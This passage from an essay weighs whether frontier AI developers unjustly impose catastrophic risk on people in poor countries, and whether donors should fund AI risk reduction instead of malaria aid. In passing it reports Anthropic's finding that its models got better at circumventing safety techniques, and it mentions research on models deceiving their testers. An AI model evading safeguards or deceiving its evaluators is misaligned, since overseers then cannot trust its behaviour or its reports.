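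Adding up benefits and risks also ignores who gets what, so enough profit for shareholders in California could justify any danger to a farmer in Niger. The usual defence of the method, that luck evens out over many decisions, works for a seat-belt law that saves 100 lives a year on average, because the law will save about that many. It doesn't work for an event that could happen only once, such as nuclear war, which is Hansson's example. So even if AI were likely to save more lives than it put at risk, that alone would not make the risk acceptable.

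### Hansson's criterion

Hansson starts from a right not to be endangered by other people's actions and asks when something else overrides it. He rejects the simplest answer, that a greater benefit to anyone is enough, because it lets one person's gain justify another's danger. He then considers allowing people to impose a risk on someone only if that person gains more from it than they stand to lose. This would rule out most driving, because strangers' car journeys don't benefit the people they endanger. So Hansson adds the idea of exchange, in which people accept the danger from one another's cars.

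People also exchange risks of different kinds. A woman may live beside a factory whose product she never buys, while she buys the product of another factory that pollutes someone else's air. Hansson allows for this by asking whether the whole system of risk-taking leaves her better off. But he imagines a society in which the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the upper class lives in safety. To rule this out, he also requires that the person exposed to a risk get a fair share of the advantages. His final criterion permits exposing someone to a risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

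Hansson's rule requires a developer to justify exposing this particular woman to the risk, whereas the analysts' rule requires it to show that the risk is worth taking in general. Hansson calls his criterion preliminary, and he writes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Risk*, that a fair system may have to make up for inequalities that disease and disability cause.

### Does frontier AI pass?

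The criterion first requires that the exposed person be part of a system of risk-taking. A defender of AI companies could say that frontier AI belongs to a worldwide exchange. A family in Niger imposes hardly any danger on Californians, but it has vaccines, mobile phones and weather forecasts that depend on technology from rich countries. Hansson's example of two factories shows that he accepts exchanges this indirect. But if everything in the exchange counts, a company can excuse any new danger by pointing to vaccines the family would have anyway.

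A better test counts only the benefits that depend on taking the risk. Most of the gains in the trials in Nigeria, Kenya and India came from methods or models that developers surpassed long ago, so those gains can't justify the risk from next year's models. Only the additional benefits of next year's models, such as drugs for neglected diseases, can justify it.

Next, the system has to benefit the person exposed to the risk. Suppose a farmer in Niger has a 4 percent chance of dying in the next ten years, and the risk of an AI catastrophe adds one percentage point. Counting only survival, AI would have to remove more than a quarter of her other risks to leave her better off. If the catastrophe adds only 0.01 points, removing one part in 400 would be enough. Published estimates of the danger differ by more than a factor of 100, so nobody can say with confidence which case we are in. Häggström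 argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. If he is right, this uncertainty is a reason against release.

Hansson doesn't define "equitable", and whether frontier AI qualifies depends on what we measure. It fails badly by income, since nearly all the money goes to a few rich countries and China. It comes closer by use, since most AI users live in developing countries, though many of them are Chinese and the heaviest users elsewhere are mostly professionals. The farmer in Niger, who probably uses no AI, closely resembles a member of Hansson's lower class, and so far AI may not have given her even the slight advantage he allowed that class.

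### Consent, a share and a say

Hansson's criterion does not cover who makes the decision. A company could decide alone to endanger everyone, pay each person generously and still meet it. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes between deciding about a risk, benefiting from it and facing it. The head of an AI company does all three. An American chatbot user faces the risk, gets some of the benefit and has a little influence through her vote. The farmer in Niger may face the risk without any benefit or say. Similarly, the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and developers and governing bodies as the most responsible for reducing the risks.

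The farmer could object that she never agreed to the risk, that she gets too little from it, or that she has no say in decisions about it. A company could remedy one of these complaints without remedying the others.

#### Consent

In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and a relative of his complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) uses the protest as an example of people who have a grievance even though the cars never injured them.

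Requiring each resident's agreement would rule out far more than self-driving cars. Hansson points out that anyone could then stop her neighbours from driving or from heating their homes with coal. Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to in an ideal negotiation, but Hansson replies that reasonable people deal with uncertainty by different rules, so there may be nothing they would all accept. Häggström also thinks requiring everyone's consent is too strict for AI, since no project that affects everyone could go ahead if each person had a veto. He wants democratic consent from the whole population, after elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know the subject well, but an American election of that kind would still give no vote to people in other countries, such as the farmer in Niger.

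AI could also make consent less meaningful. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a system so persuasive that it could get almost anyone to accept almost any deal. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had her own qualified AI adviser.

#### A share of the gains

Bostrom and colleagues make the best-known argument that people exposed to AI's risks are owed part of its benefits. They describe a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If developers build a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, she will share the risk that it destroys humanity. They conclude that fairness requires giving her a corresponding share of the benefits if the system turns out well.

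Bostrom and colleagues extend this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which governments should consider arranging compensation for people whom others put at risk, even if no harm occurs. Ordinary law mostly makes people pay after an accident. They think payment for the risk itself matters most when payment afterwards is impossible, because the victims are dead or the culprit can't afford it. An AI catastrophe could meet both conditions. They also warn that charging people for the risks they create without crediting them for the benefits they bring to others could discourage useful experiments.

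Endörfer sees compensation for actual harm as a compromise between banning a dangerous but valuable activity and letting it go ahead freely. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* is stricter, arguing that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what anyone could realistically repair. Because nobody could repair the damage from an AI catastrophe, Bostrom and colleagues recommend paying people in advance, while the stricter view gives a reason to forbid the risk. Paying in advance seems enough when the chance of disaster is tiny, but much less adequate at 10 percent, because few people would think that a payment entitled a company to take that chance with their children's lives.

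The girl's claim to compensation doesn't depend on her being poor. A Norwegian child faces the same chance of extinction and has the same claim, but she is more likely to have received some compensation already, through her country's savings or her parents' jobs.

#### A say in the decision

Many democratic theorists accept the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. According to Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, the basic idea is that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because without one they are subject to forces they can hardly control. In practice, countries give votes to their own citizens. The political theorists Fung and Gray note that this leaves outsiders with no democratic way to protect their interests, however deeply a decision affects them.

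The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it is hard to apply, because who is affected depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, Goodin therefore argued that the vote should go to everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for most decisions is nearly everyone on Earth. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he still maintained that an ideal world would limit only what people may vote about, not who gets a vote.

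Many critics think a theory must be mistaken if it gives Kenyans a vote on Norwegian school budgets. One fix is to give people more say the more they have at stake. This works unusually well for an AI catastrophe, because Kenyans and Norwegians would both lose their lives in an extinction, whereas a Norwegian school budget matters much more to Norwegians. The revised principle does not support giving everyone a vote on chatbot prices.

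Maheshwari and Nyholm explain the wrong differently. They draw on republican political theory, which holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree because the master could change his mind at any time. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that people suffer the same kind of wrong, which they call domination, when others can endanger them without any check. By this account, the farmer still has a complaint when OpenAI shelves a model for safety reasons, as it did in September 2026, because the company could have released it and she could not have stopped it.

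The same theory explains why the risk from traffic is acceptable. A driver can kill a pedestrian, but licences, speed limits and courts constrain him, and in a democracy the pedestrian can vote for the people who write those rules. A farmer in Niger has no such control over an American company or the government that regulates it.

### Two dams

The example of a dam helps show which complaints an improvement would answer. *Imposed Risk Controversies*, an article published by the Cato Institute, lists dams, nuclear reactors and germ laboratories as examples of imposed risk. Suppose a company builds a dam upstream of a village of 1,000 people without asking them, and sends all the electricity to a distant city. Each year the dam has a one in 10,000 chance of bursting and killing everyone in the village. The villagers can make all three complaints.

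Now suppose the company connects the village to the dam. Electric water pumps and a refrigerator for the clinic's vaccines save two lives a year, while the dam kills 0.1 people a year on average. The villagers are now safer than before, and if they get a fair share of the electricity, they have no complaint about how the gains are divided.

The villagers still had no part in the decision. A patient cured by an operation she never agreed to has a similar grievance, even though she is better off. Leaving people out of the decision can also lead to deaths. A second spillway, a channel that releases floodwater safely, might halve the chance of the dam bursting for a small extra cost. Villagers with some power over the project would have insisted on one, but giving them free electricity gives the company no reason to build it.

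Finally, suppose the villagers vote on the dam and approve it by 600 to 400. The 400 have not consented, but most people would think the company could go ahead, provided the 400 got the same electricity and protection as everyone else. So for risks of this size, a fair say seems to be enough.

Frontier AI falls somewhere between the first two dams. Some of its benefits reach poor countries, mostly the better-off people there, and the companies chose the safeguards by themselves. The comparison is too favorable to AI in one way, because engineers can estimate from long experience how often dams burst, and nobody has comparable experience of advanced AI.

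### Do these duties stop at the border?

Suppose the dam is in a rich country and the village is just across the border in a poor one. In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that people owe one another economic equality only if they live under the same state, because that state forces its laws on all of them and claims to act in their name. He thought we owe foreigners less, though we must not kill, enslave or coerce them, and we should help those in extreme need. On this view, the villagers can't demand an equal share of the electricity or a vote in the neighbouring country, but they can demand that the dam not drown them. The builder can meet that demand only by keeping the chance of a burst low, so the villagers must be able to demand that too.

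Thomas Pogge thinks the border matters much less. As Sahebi and Formosa explain, Pogge thinks the rich and the global poor are tied together by a shared history of colonialism and slavery, by dependence on the same natural resources, which rich countries and their companies largely exploit, and by a single economic order that keeps them unequal. He thinks people who benefit from such institutions have a duty of justice to reform them. Pogge's view would make Hansson's criterion more demanding. If past injustice helped to make the village poor, the company can't defend the dam just by showing that it leaves the villagers slightly less poor.

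Critics of Pogge argue that bad government at home explains more of the world's poverty than global rules do. This objection is weaker in the case of an AI catastrophe, because nothing Niger's government did or failed to do would have caused it. Sahebi and Formosa think Pogge's approach suits AI regulation in particular. They cite the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who finds that American, Chinese and European rules shape the digital economy everywhere. They consider it a procedural injustice that other countries had little or no part in writing those rules.

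Nagel and Pogge therefore disagree about how much of the gains the farmer can claim and whether she is entitled to help write the rules, but they agree that foreigners may not put her in serious danger for their own profit. Governments already accept something similar for rivers. A 1997 United Nations convention requires a country to notify its neighbours before it builds anything on a shared river that could seriously harm them, and to consult them if they object, though it gives them no veto. China and Turkey, which control the upper reaches of several large rivers, voted against it. No treaty in force requires a government to notify other countries before a company releases a frontier model.

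### Objections

*Poor people might accept the gamble.* Someone whose children may die of malaria has more to gain from fast medical progress than someone in Oslo, and may think a small risk of catastrophe worth taking. Some poor people would probably accept such a risk, though how much they would accept is a separate question. Their governments have used their limited influence at the UN mainly to ask for more AI. According to research at Stockholm University, the strength of a person's right against a risk depends on her own attitude to risk. If so, people who welcome the gamble have weaker complaints than people who dread it.

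But whether people would accept a risk depends on what they would get in return. Hansson's lower class might also accept its slight advantage if the only alternative were to live outside society, which is why he added the requirement of fairness. Poverty makes people accept bad terms, and their acceptance doesn't make those terms fair. Companies that expect poor people to agree also have little reason not to ask them. The objection that the poor would accept the risk is useful mainly against anyone who claims to know that they would refuse.

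Developers can wrong others by risking extinction even though they would die too. "Exploitation" is probably the wrong word for this, because it usually means taking unfair advantage of another person's weakness, and the developers and their families face the same danger. But Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has started to open, saving five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver would wrong his passengers if he jumped without asking, even though he would die with them if the jump failed. Developers also stand to gain far more than a farmer does if the gamble succeeds, and they would be better protected in a disaster smaller than extinction. Hansson's requirement of fairness rules out equal danger with unequal gains.

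Developers often say that if they didn't build a system, a less careful company would. If that is true, a single company may add little to the danger by going ahead, or may even reduce it. The complaint of injustice then applies mainly to the governments that could end the race and don't, which fits Pogge's view that people can be responsible for institutions as well as for their own acts.

Most people think a man who plays Russian roulette on someone asleep wrongs the sleeper, even if the gun doesn't fire and the sleeper never finds out. Smith notes that a court could rightly punish him. The philosopher Judith Thomson called a risk that never turns into harm a "pure" risk. The example counts against the objection that such a risk wrongs nobody because it takes nothing from anyone. John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, compares a risk to a trap laid across someone's path, which takes away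 a safe option even if the person never steps on it.

A harder case is the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. Häggström recalls that physicists first looked into whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They found this very unlikely but recommended further work, and the test went ahead. We now know that it could not have happened, so in one sense nobody was in danger, but the people in charge didn't know that. Hansson gives the similar case of an engineer who sends a heavy load over a bridge that she thinks has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. Even if the bridge holds, she made the wrong decision. We have to judge developers by what they know when they release a model. If frontier AI turns out well, that won't show that they were entitled to take the risk.

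### Which complaints survive

Requiring each person's consent to a risk is too strict, because it would forbid traffic as well as AI. The objection that the gains are shared unfairly still holds, but how much people can claim depends on whether distributive justice applies across borders. If Nagel is right, the farmer in Niger can claim compensation for the danger, and if Pogge is right, she can also claim a fair share of the gains.

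The complaint about having no say is harder to satisfy, because developers can't resolve it by giving people free models or cash. Nagel would not give outsiders a vote, but even the duty not to harm them, which he accepts, supports warnings and independent checks, which frontier developers could offer now. Germans could make this complaint too, but people in poor countries have a stronger case overall because they get less of the gains and have fewer ways to protect themselves.

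Premise 4 is therefore right if narrowed to the claim that it is unjust to impose a serious risk on people who get no fair share of the gains and have no influence over the danger. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were one in billions, like the risk from her neighbour's toaster, the farmer could not demand a say over frontier AI. But even the superforecasters' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is 0.38 percent, or about one in 260, which is millions of times the toaster risk.

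## Whether helping the global poor means funding AI risk reduction

Someone who accepts that AI developers are wronging people in poor countries may still wonder whether to fund AI risk reduction instead of bed nets. Premise 5 is that the risk is large enough, and cheap enough to reduce, for AI risk reduction to compete with aid. We can test this by comparing what the same money would do in each use. For simplicity, we assume for now that making AI safer does not delay any of its benefits.

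### The break-even point

GiveWell is an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. For grants made from 2022 to 2024, its *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates the cost of saving a life at $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 with payments to Nigerian parents who have their babies vaccinated, and $5,500 with bed nets. At a round figure of $5,000 per life, $1 billion would save 200,000 lives.

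Human extinction would kill everyone in developing countries, 6.79 billion people according to the World Bank's *Population, Total for Low and Middle Income Countries* (2026). If $1 billion of aid would save 200,000 of them, then $1 billion of AI risk reduction must cut the chance of extinction by 200,000 ÷ 6.79 billion to save as many on average. That is about 0.0029 percentage points, or 1 in 34,000. AI risk reduction therefore does better than aid if it can cut the chance by 0.01 percentage points for less than $3.4 billion.

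The answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Cut in the chance of disaster that $1 billion must achieve |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0029 points |
| Aid saves a life for $3,500 | 0.0042 points |
| Aid saves a life for $10,000 | 0.0015 points |
| Only the 800 million or so poorest people count | 0.025 points |
| Years of life count, instead of lives | about 0.0044 points |
| The disaster kills 3 percent of people in developing countries, not everyone | 0.1 points |

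The $10,000 figure may be closer to the truth for a very large gift. Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has committed more than $1 billion over the past decade to programmes that GiveWell recommended, and believes the money has saved over 100,000 lives (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). That could be as much as $10,000 per life, although some of the grants, such as one that adds iron to flour in India, mainly improve health.

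The fourth row matters most to a donor who cares about extreme poverty. Bed nets go to some of the poorest families in the world, while preventing extinction also saves well-off people in cities like Shanghai. If the donor counts only the poorest, AI work has to achieve more than eight times as much. The fifth row adjusts for age. GiveWell's programmes mostly save children under five, who might live another 60 years, while an average person in a developing country has perhaps 40 years left. People alive today would lose even fewer years if the catastrophe came decades from now.

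### What evidence could show that the money works

How hard it is to break even depends partly on how likely extinction is to begin with. If the chance is 10 percent, $1 billion has to remove only a tiny fraction of that risk to break even.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Part of that chance $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% (the lower of Amodei's figures) | 1 part in 3,400 |
| 3% (median of AI specialists in the 2022 tournament) | 1 part in 1,000 |
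| 0.38% (median of superforecasters) | 1 part in 130 |
| 0.01% | 1 part in 3.4 |

Nobody can directly measure how much a project changes existential risk. The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2026) points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that a randomised trial would need several copies of the world. He suggests breaking a project into steps and estimating the chance of success at each one.

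For example, suppose $1 billion of research has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a safeguard that nobody would otherwise have found in time. Suppose also that developers have a 1 in 10 chance of adopting it, and that it would then remove a fifth of the risk. On average, the money removes 1/500 of the risk. The research does about twice as well as aid if the chance of extinction is 3 percent, and about a quarter as well if it is the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

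Evidence can bear on each of these steps. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model in September 2026 suggests that safety tests can change what a company releases. Anthropic's report that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques is a reason to lower our estimate of the chance that any safeguard will last. Sempere suggests comparing people who barely won a place on a research fellowship with those who narrowly missed one. The comparison could show whether the fellowship produces more safety researchers, but not whether having more researchers makes extinction less likely.

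The case for donating to AI risk reduction is usually weakest on whether the work would have happened anyway. Anthropic has enough revenue to pay for any safety research it considers useful. A donor's money is more likely to make a difference on work that companies have no reason to fund, such as independent testing or campaigns for rules that would bind them.

### Published estimates

Sempere estimated the value of technical safety research by guessing that 300 to 10,000 people do it, that each costs $70,000 to $150,000 per year, that they have worked on the problem for three to seven years, and that together they have reduced the risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. This gave a cost of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. The median was about $27 million, roughly 130 times better than the break-even point.

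Even the top of Sempere's range is more cost-effective than bed nets, but the range leaves out some combinations of his own guesses. If 10,000 people had each cost $150,000 a year for seven years and reduced the risk by only 0.01 points, the cost would be $10.5 billion, three times worse than bed nets. More importantly, the result depends mostly on the guess that the field has reduced the risk at all. His only reason for the lower limit is that the reduction is "not completely insignificant".

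Sempere also reports the default settings of a model by Rethink Priorities, in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces the risk by 0.6 percent. If that means percentage points, the cost is $130 million to $330 million per 0.01 points. He gives $1.6 million to $4 million, which appears to be an arithmetic error. Rethink Priorities offered the settings as an illustration, not a finding.

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, which counts only people who are already alive, is much less favourable. It starts from a 1 percent chance of extinction this century and supposes that spending $1 billion every year would lower that chance to 0.99 percent, an assumption borrowed from research on biological threats. Each year of life saved then costs between $1,500 and $26,000, while Coefficient Giving now expects its global health grants to save a year of healthy life for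 $100.

| Estimate | Cost of cutting the risk by 0.01 points | Compared with aid at $5,000 per life |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, technical safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | 3 to 1,900 times better |
| Rethink Priorities' default settings | $130 million to $330 million | 10 to 26 times better |
| *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* | $100 billion | about 30 times worse |

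These estimates differ by a factor of more than 50,000, and none is based on a measured reduction in risk. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time, reached an estimate in the middle of the range. It found that work on existential risks, which threaten extinction or something equally permanent, is about as cost-effective as work on other causes when only people now alive are counted.

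Counting future generations would strongly favour preventing extinction, because extinction would also prevent billions of later lives. But that argument is not about poverty. Most people who give to malaria charities want to help people who exist or soon will, and they can do so without any view on whether it would be bad for humanity to end.

A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* guessed that extra donations do 10 to 100 times less good than the first $1 billion spent on existential risk. If Sempere's median applies to that early money, a hundredfold drop would raise the cost to $2.7 billion per 0.01 points, and extra donations would be only slightly better than aid.

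### What injustice adds

The calculation so far has treated an AI catastrophe as nobody's fault, like an asteroid strike. If developers and their governments are imposing the risk unjustly, they ought to pay for reducing it.

The American government also has reason to pay much more than an aid donor would. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million when they decide what safety measures are worth (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). The United States has about 340 million people, so cutting the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves 34,000 American lives on average, worth $340 billion at that rate. An aid donor should pay at most $3.4 billion for the same cut. A project can therefore be far too expensive for a malaria charity's supporters and still be well worth its price to the American government, even if that government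 gives no weight to people in Niger.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its national income during COVID-19 to reduce a death risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He thinks spending $100 billion on AI risk is easy to justify. But he had no data on how well such spending would work, so he simulated cases in which money could remove anywhere from none to all of the risk. In a third of his simulations, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. He also asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research, which would put the cost on the companies that create the danger.

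Injustice may also make the harm itself worse. Many people think it is worse to die because someone gambled with your life than to die of a disease that nobody caused. If a donor counts each death from an unjustly imposed risk as two, the break-even point falls by half, to about 0.0015 points per $1 billion. But estimates differ by a factor of thousands, so this change would seldom decide where the money should go. And if Pogge is right that global institutions unjustly keep people poor, a child's death from malaria is often an injustice too and should also count double.

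The fact that a harm is unjust does not determine where a donor's next dollar does the most good. Suppose a man pushes one child into a pond and walks away, while two other children fall into a second pond by accident. The man owes the first child a rescue, and a court should punish him for leaving. A passer-by who can reach only one pond should still go to the second, where she can save two children.

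### When those responsible do nothing

The passer-by can't ignore the first child just because the drowning is somebody else's fault. If the first pond is the only one she can reach, she has to go in. So one reply to the argument about who ought to pay is that when developers and governments fail to protect people, the duty to do so passes to others.

The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that every basic right creates three duties: to avoid depriving people of what the right protects, to protect them from others who would deprive them of it, and to help them if they have been deprived. If a company breaks the first duty by endangering people, governments still have the second. In 2005 UN member states accepted a similar idea for mass atrocities. Each state must protect its own population from genocide, and if it manifestly fails, other states should be prepared to act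 through the UN.

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy limits this duty to the share of good each person would have to do if everyone did their part, so one person's failure does not increase what others owe. On his view, a donor who already gives her fair share does nothing wrong by declining to take on AI companies' duties. That seems too lenient in the pond case, since most people would blame a passer-by who had already saved one child that day but refused to save another when he could easily do so.

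Even if Murphy is wrong and the duty to protect passes to the donor, she would have the same kind of duty towards children at risk of malaria, whose own governments have often failed them too. She would therefore have a reason to help both groups, but would still have to compare what her money can do for each.

The claim of injustice can also help her in practice, because a campaign that can point to a wrong has a better chance than one that asks for charity, and the government it addresses is the one that owes the money. If a $10 million campaign had a 1 in 50 chance of persuading the American government to spend another $1 billion on reducing AI risk, it would produce $20 million of spending on average, twice what it cost. No one knows how often such campaigns work. Researchers could in theory test lobbying in different times and places, but Sempere thinks there are too few cases to learn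 much.

### Guesses against measurements

A donor may reasonably distrust a comparison between a measured number of lives saved and a guess. Repeated trials have shown that bed nets save children's lives. A large trial of an antibiotic that Coefficient Giving now funds for infants in Burkina Faso found that it reduced child deaths by roughly 14 percent. No comparable evidence supports any estimate of the lives that AI risk reduction would save.

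An estimate can be useful even if it is a guess. Suppose there is only a 1 in 100 chance that Sempere's median is right, and that otherwise the research achieves nothing. The average cost per 0.01 points is then $2.7 billion, which is still slightly better than aid. A sceptic would therefore have to be about 99 percent sure that the research is useless to prefer aid.

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, gave a reason for being that sceptical. Most attempts to do good achieve little, he argued, so a spectacular estimate based on thin evidence is more likely to be wrong than right. The estimates for AI risk fit that description well.

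The possibility of doing harm weakens the case for funding more. Sempere notes that people from the community that worried early about AI helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their success attracted competitors who may worry less. He counted only the benefits in his calculation. A project that is 55 percent likely to lower the risk and 45 percent likely to raise it by the same amount has only a tenth of the expected value of one certain to lower it by that amount. Donors can limit the danger of doing harm by choosing projects that are hard to misuse, such as screening DNA orders, but money can also go into "safety" work that mainly makes AI products more attractive to buyers.

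### A donation too small to change anything

At the break-even point, a donor who gives $1,000 to AI risk reduction has a 1 in 34 billion chance of preventing extinction. If she buys bed nets instead, she has about a one in five chance of saving a child. On average, each choice saves a fifth of a life in developing countries, but the donation to AI risk reduction will almost certainly make no difference.

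Whether this matters depends on what she wants. If she wants to be reasonably confident that she helped someone, she should buy the nets. If she most wants to prevent the worst outcomes, she has a reason to lean toward funding AI risk reduction, because extinction is far worse than any disaster a malaria charity can prevent. A general rule that lets everyone ignore tiny chances would also be hard to defend, since a million donors giving $1,000 each would together provide the whole $1 billion. Even then, the chance of preventing extinction would be only 1 in 34,000, so some people would still call the money wasted.

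The objection is weaker for work on smaller disasters. A network that helps governments detect outbreaks early could save lives in an ordinary epidemic as well as in one that AI helped to start. The value of funding it doesn't depend entirely on preventing extinction, and officials can see within a few years whether it detects outbreaks.

### What poor countries ask for

It is hard to defend giving money on behalf of people who have asked for something else, and African governments mostly ask for development. Iluobe and Selvan studied how these governments talk about AI by reading 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten of them and the African Union from 2023 to 2026. They also rated the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union.

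All the strategies strongly emphasized development. Nigeria links AI to its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Attention to safety varied much more. Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies scored high, while those of Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia scored low. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its speeches scored low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

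The safety concerns that did appear were mostly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these proximate risks, as opposed to structural risks such as concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology and advanced systems that pursue harmful goals, which the documents largely left out. The ratings depend on two researchers' judgement, and language barriers kept some documents out of the sample. The documents contain what governments say in public, which may not be what officials worry about in private. Most African states have no AI strategy, so attention to long-term risk across the continent is probably lower than in this sample.

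Development banks have similar priorities. The World Bank advises poor countries to adopt AI quickly, start with voluntary industry standards, and apply existing laws if those fail. It wants governments to prevent mainly those harms that would damage public trust, such as biased decisions and breaches of privacy.

Opinion surveys fit the same pattern only loosely. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 32 countries and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about AI products and to expect more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to be nervous. But Asia includes Japan and South Korea, and Ipsos interviews people mostly online, so in poorer countries it reaches mainly educated, urban people. Ipsos also found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common worldwide, often in the same people.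 Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed 25 countries, including some in sub-Saharan Africa, and found more people concerned than excited. Enthusiasm for a chatbot is also weak evidence of how large a risk of disaster someone would accept to have it.

#### Lack of capacity and company influence

Iluobe and Selvan consider the possibility that AI safety is a luxury, which governments will attend to once people have clinics and electricity. They think this is only part of the explanation, since AI is already causing harm in Africa and decisions made now about infrastructure and standards will be hard to reverse. They also suggest that disinformation gets more attention than long-term risks because officials can handle it with existing laws and regulators, and because deepfakes often target politicians. Long-term risks have no identifiable victims yet and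 no obvious ministry to deal with them. Their other suggestion is that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent.

The first explanation is partly convincing, since a government with a single official for AI is unlikely to develop a position on misaligned systems. But capacity can't be the whole explanation. Egypt is several times richer per person than Rwanda, yet its strategy paid less attention to safety. The United States has more expertise than any other country, and its president called fears about AI a hoax. The evidence for company influence is weaker. Iluobe and Selvan cite research on the growing power of technology companies over policy on generative AI, but that does not show that a company shaped any particular African strategy.

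If governments of poor countries overlook long-term AI risk because nobody there has had time to study it, their silence is weak evidence that their citizens would accept that risk. The silence is still good evidence that citizens want electricity, jobs and health care, and funding AI risk reduction deprives them of these if the money would otherwise have paid for them. A mother in Burkina Faso would probably choose malaria medicine for her child over AI risk reduction.

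Donors to global health don't usually follow governments' stated priorities either, or they would fund more roads and power stations. GiveWell chooses programmes by how much good they do, partly because the families they help have little influence over their governments. A donor who pays for AI risk reduction on behalf of the poor also decides for them, with much less evidence that it helps them. Iluobe and Selvan's recommendation avoids this, since they want African governments to take part in international work on AI safety themselves. Paying for testers and diplomats in countries that want them would reduce AI risk a little and give those countries more say.

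### What global health donors are doing

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its planned gift to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. Most of the money comes from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving is also rapidly expanding its funding for work on AI risk, and it did not take money from either cause to fund the other.

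Coefficient Giving's main reason for giving so much so soon was that it expects other donors to have more money later, which will make the cheapest opportunities harder to find. A secondary reason was that if people manage advanced AI safely, the world could become so much richer that poor countries need less aid, so a fixed sum would do more good now than in twenty years. A donor who takes AI seriously can therefore conclude that she should buy more bed nets this year. Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about how soon such AI will arrive.

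*Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a forum post from early 2025, argued that charities of every kind should check whether their projects would still make sense if AI changed the world within 10 to 15 years, but it did not ask everyone to switch to AI safety. Bed nets pass that test easily because they save children within a season or two. A school programme meant to raise wages in 2045 is riskier, since nobody knows which skills employers will want by then.

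Some readers objected that clever people often make confident predictions that fail, as Paul Ehrlich did when he predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968). They added that, judging by financial markets, investors did not expect AI to transform the economy soon. The market objection is weaker now that investors value the leading AI companies so highly, although investors can hope for a very profitable product without expecting AI to transform the economy.

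Rethink Priorities advises global health funders to keep their traditional programmes and to hold AI projects to the same standards of evidence. It also wants them to take up subjects they have mostly left to others: trade policy, access to AI companies' intellectual property, the mining of minerals for chips, and regulators in poor countries that can stand up to AI companies. It warns that companies facing stricter rules at home may move risky products to countries that can't inspect them. These proposals address harms much more likely than extinction. Rethink Priorities deliberately left superintelligence out of its analysis, so it leaves open whether preventing extinction is a better use of aid money.

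On present evidence, premise 5 is plausible but unproved. The break-even point is low enough for good AI work to beat aid if the risk is above 1 percent and donors can find projects that companies would not pay for, but modest changes in these guesses would reverse the result. This uncertain case is still a good reason for a large funder to support some AI work alongside health programmes, especially work that makes developers and their governments pay what they owe. It does not show that everyone who cares about poverty should do so, and a donor who keeps giving to malaria charities is not failing the poor.

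## What slower AI development would cost poor countries

The comparison between AI safety and bed nets assumed that making AI safer delays none of its benefits. That is roughly true of some safety work, such as studying why models deceive their testers or running a network that detects outbreaks. But a two-year pause in building more capable models would delay any cures those models would have found, and some people would die waiting. A donor who funds a campaign for a pause has to count those deaths, many of which would be in poor countries.

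### Which measures slow AI down

| Measure | Effect on frontier development | Effect on access in poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research, incident reports, DNA screening, outbreak detection | Little or none | Little or none |
| Tests before a model's release | Weeks or months of delay | New models arrive later |
| Licences for the largest training runs | Higher costs, especially for small developers | Fewer suppliers to choose from |
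| Pause on training more capable models | Development stops while the pause lasts | Existing models stay available |
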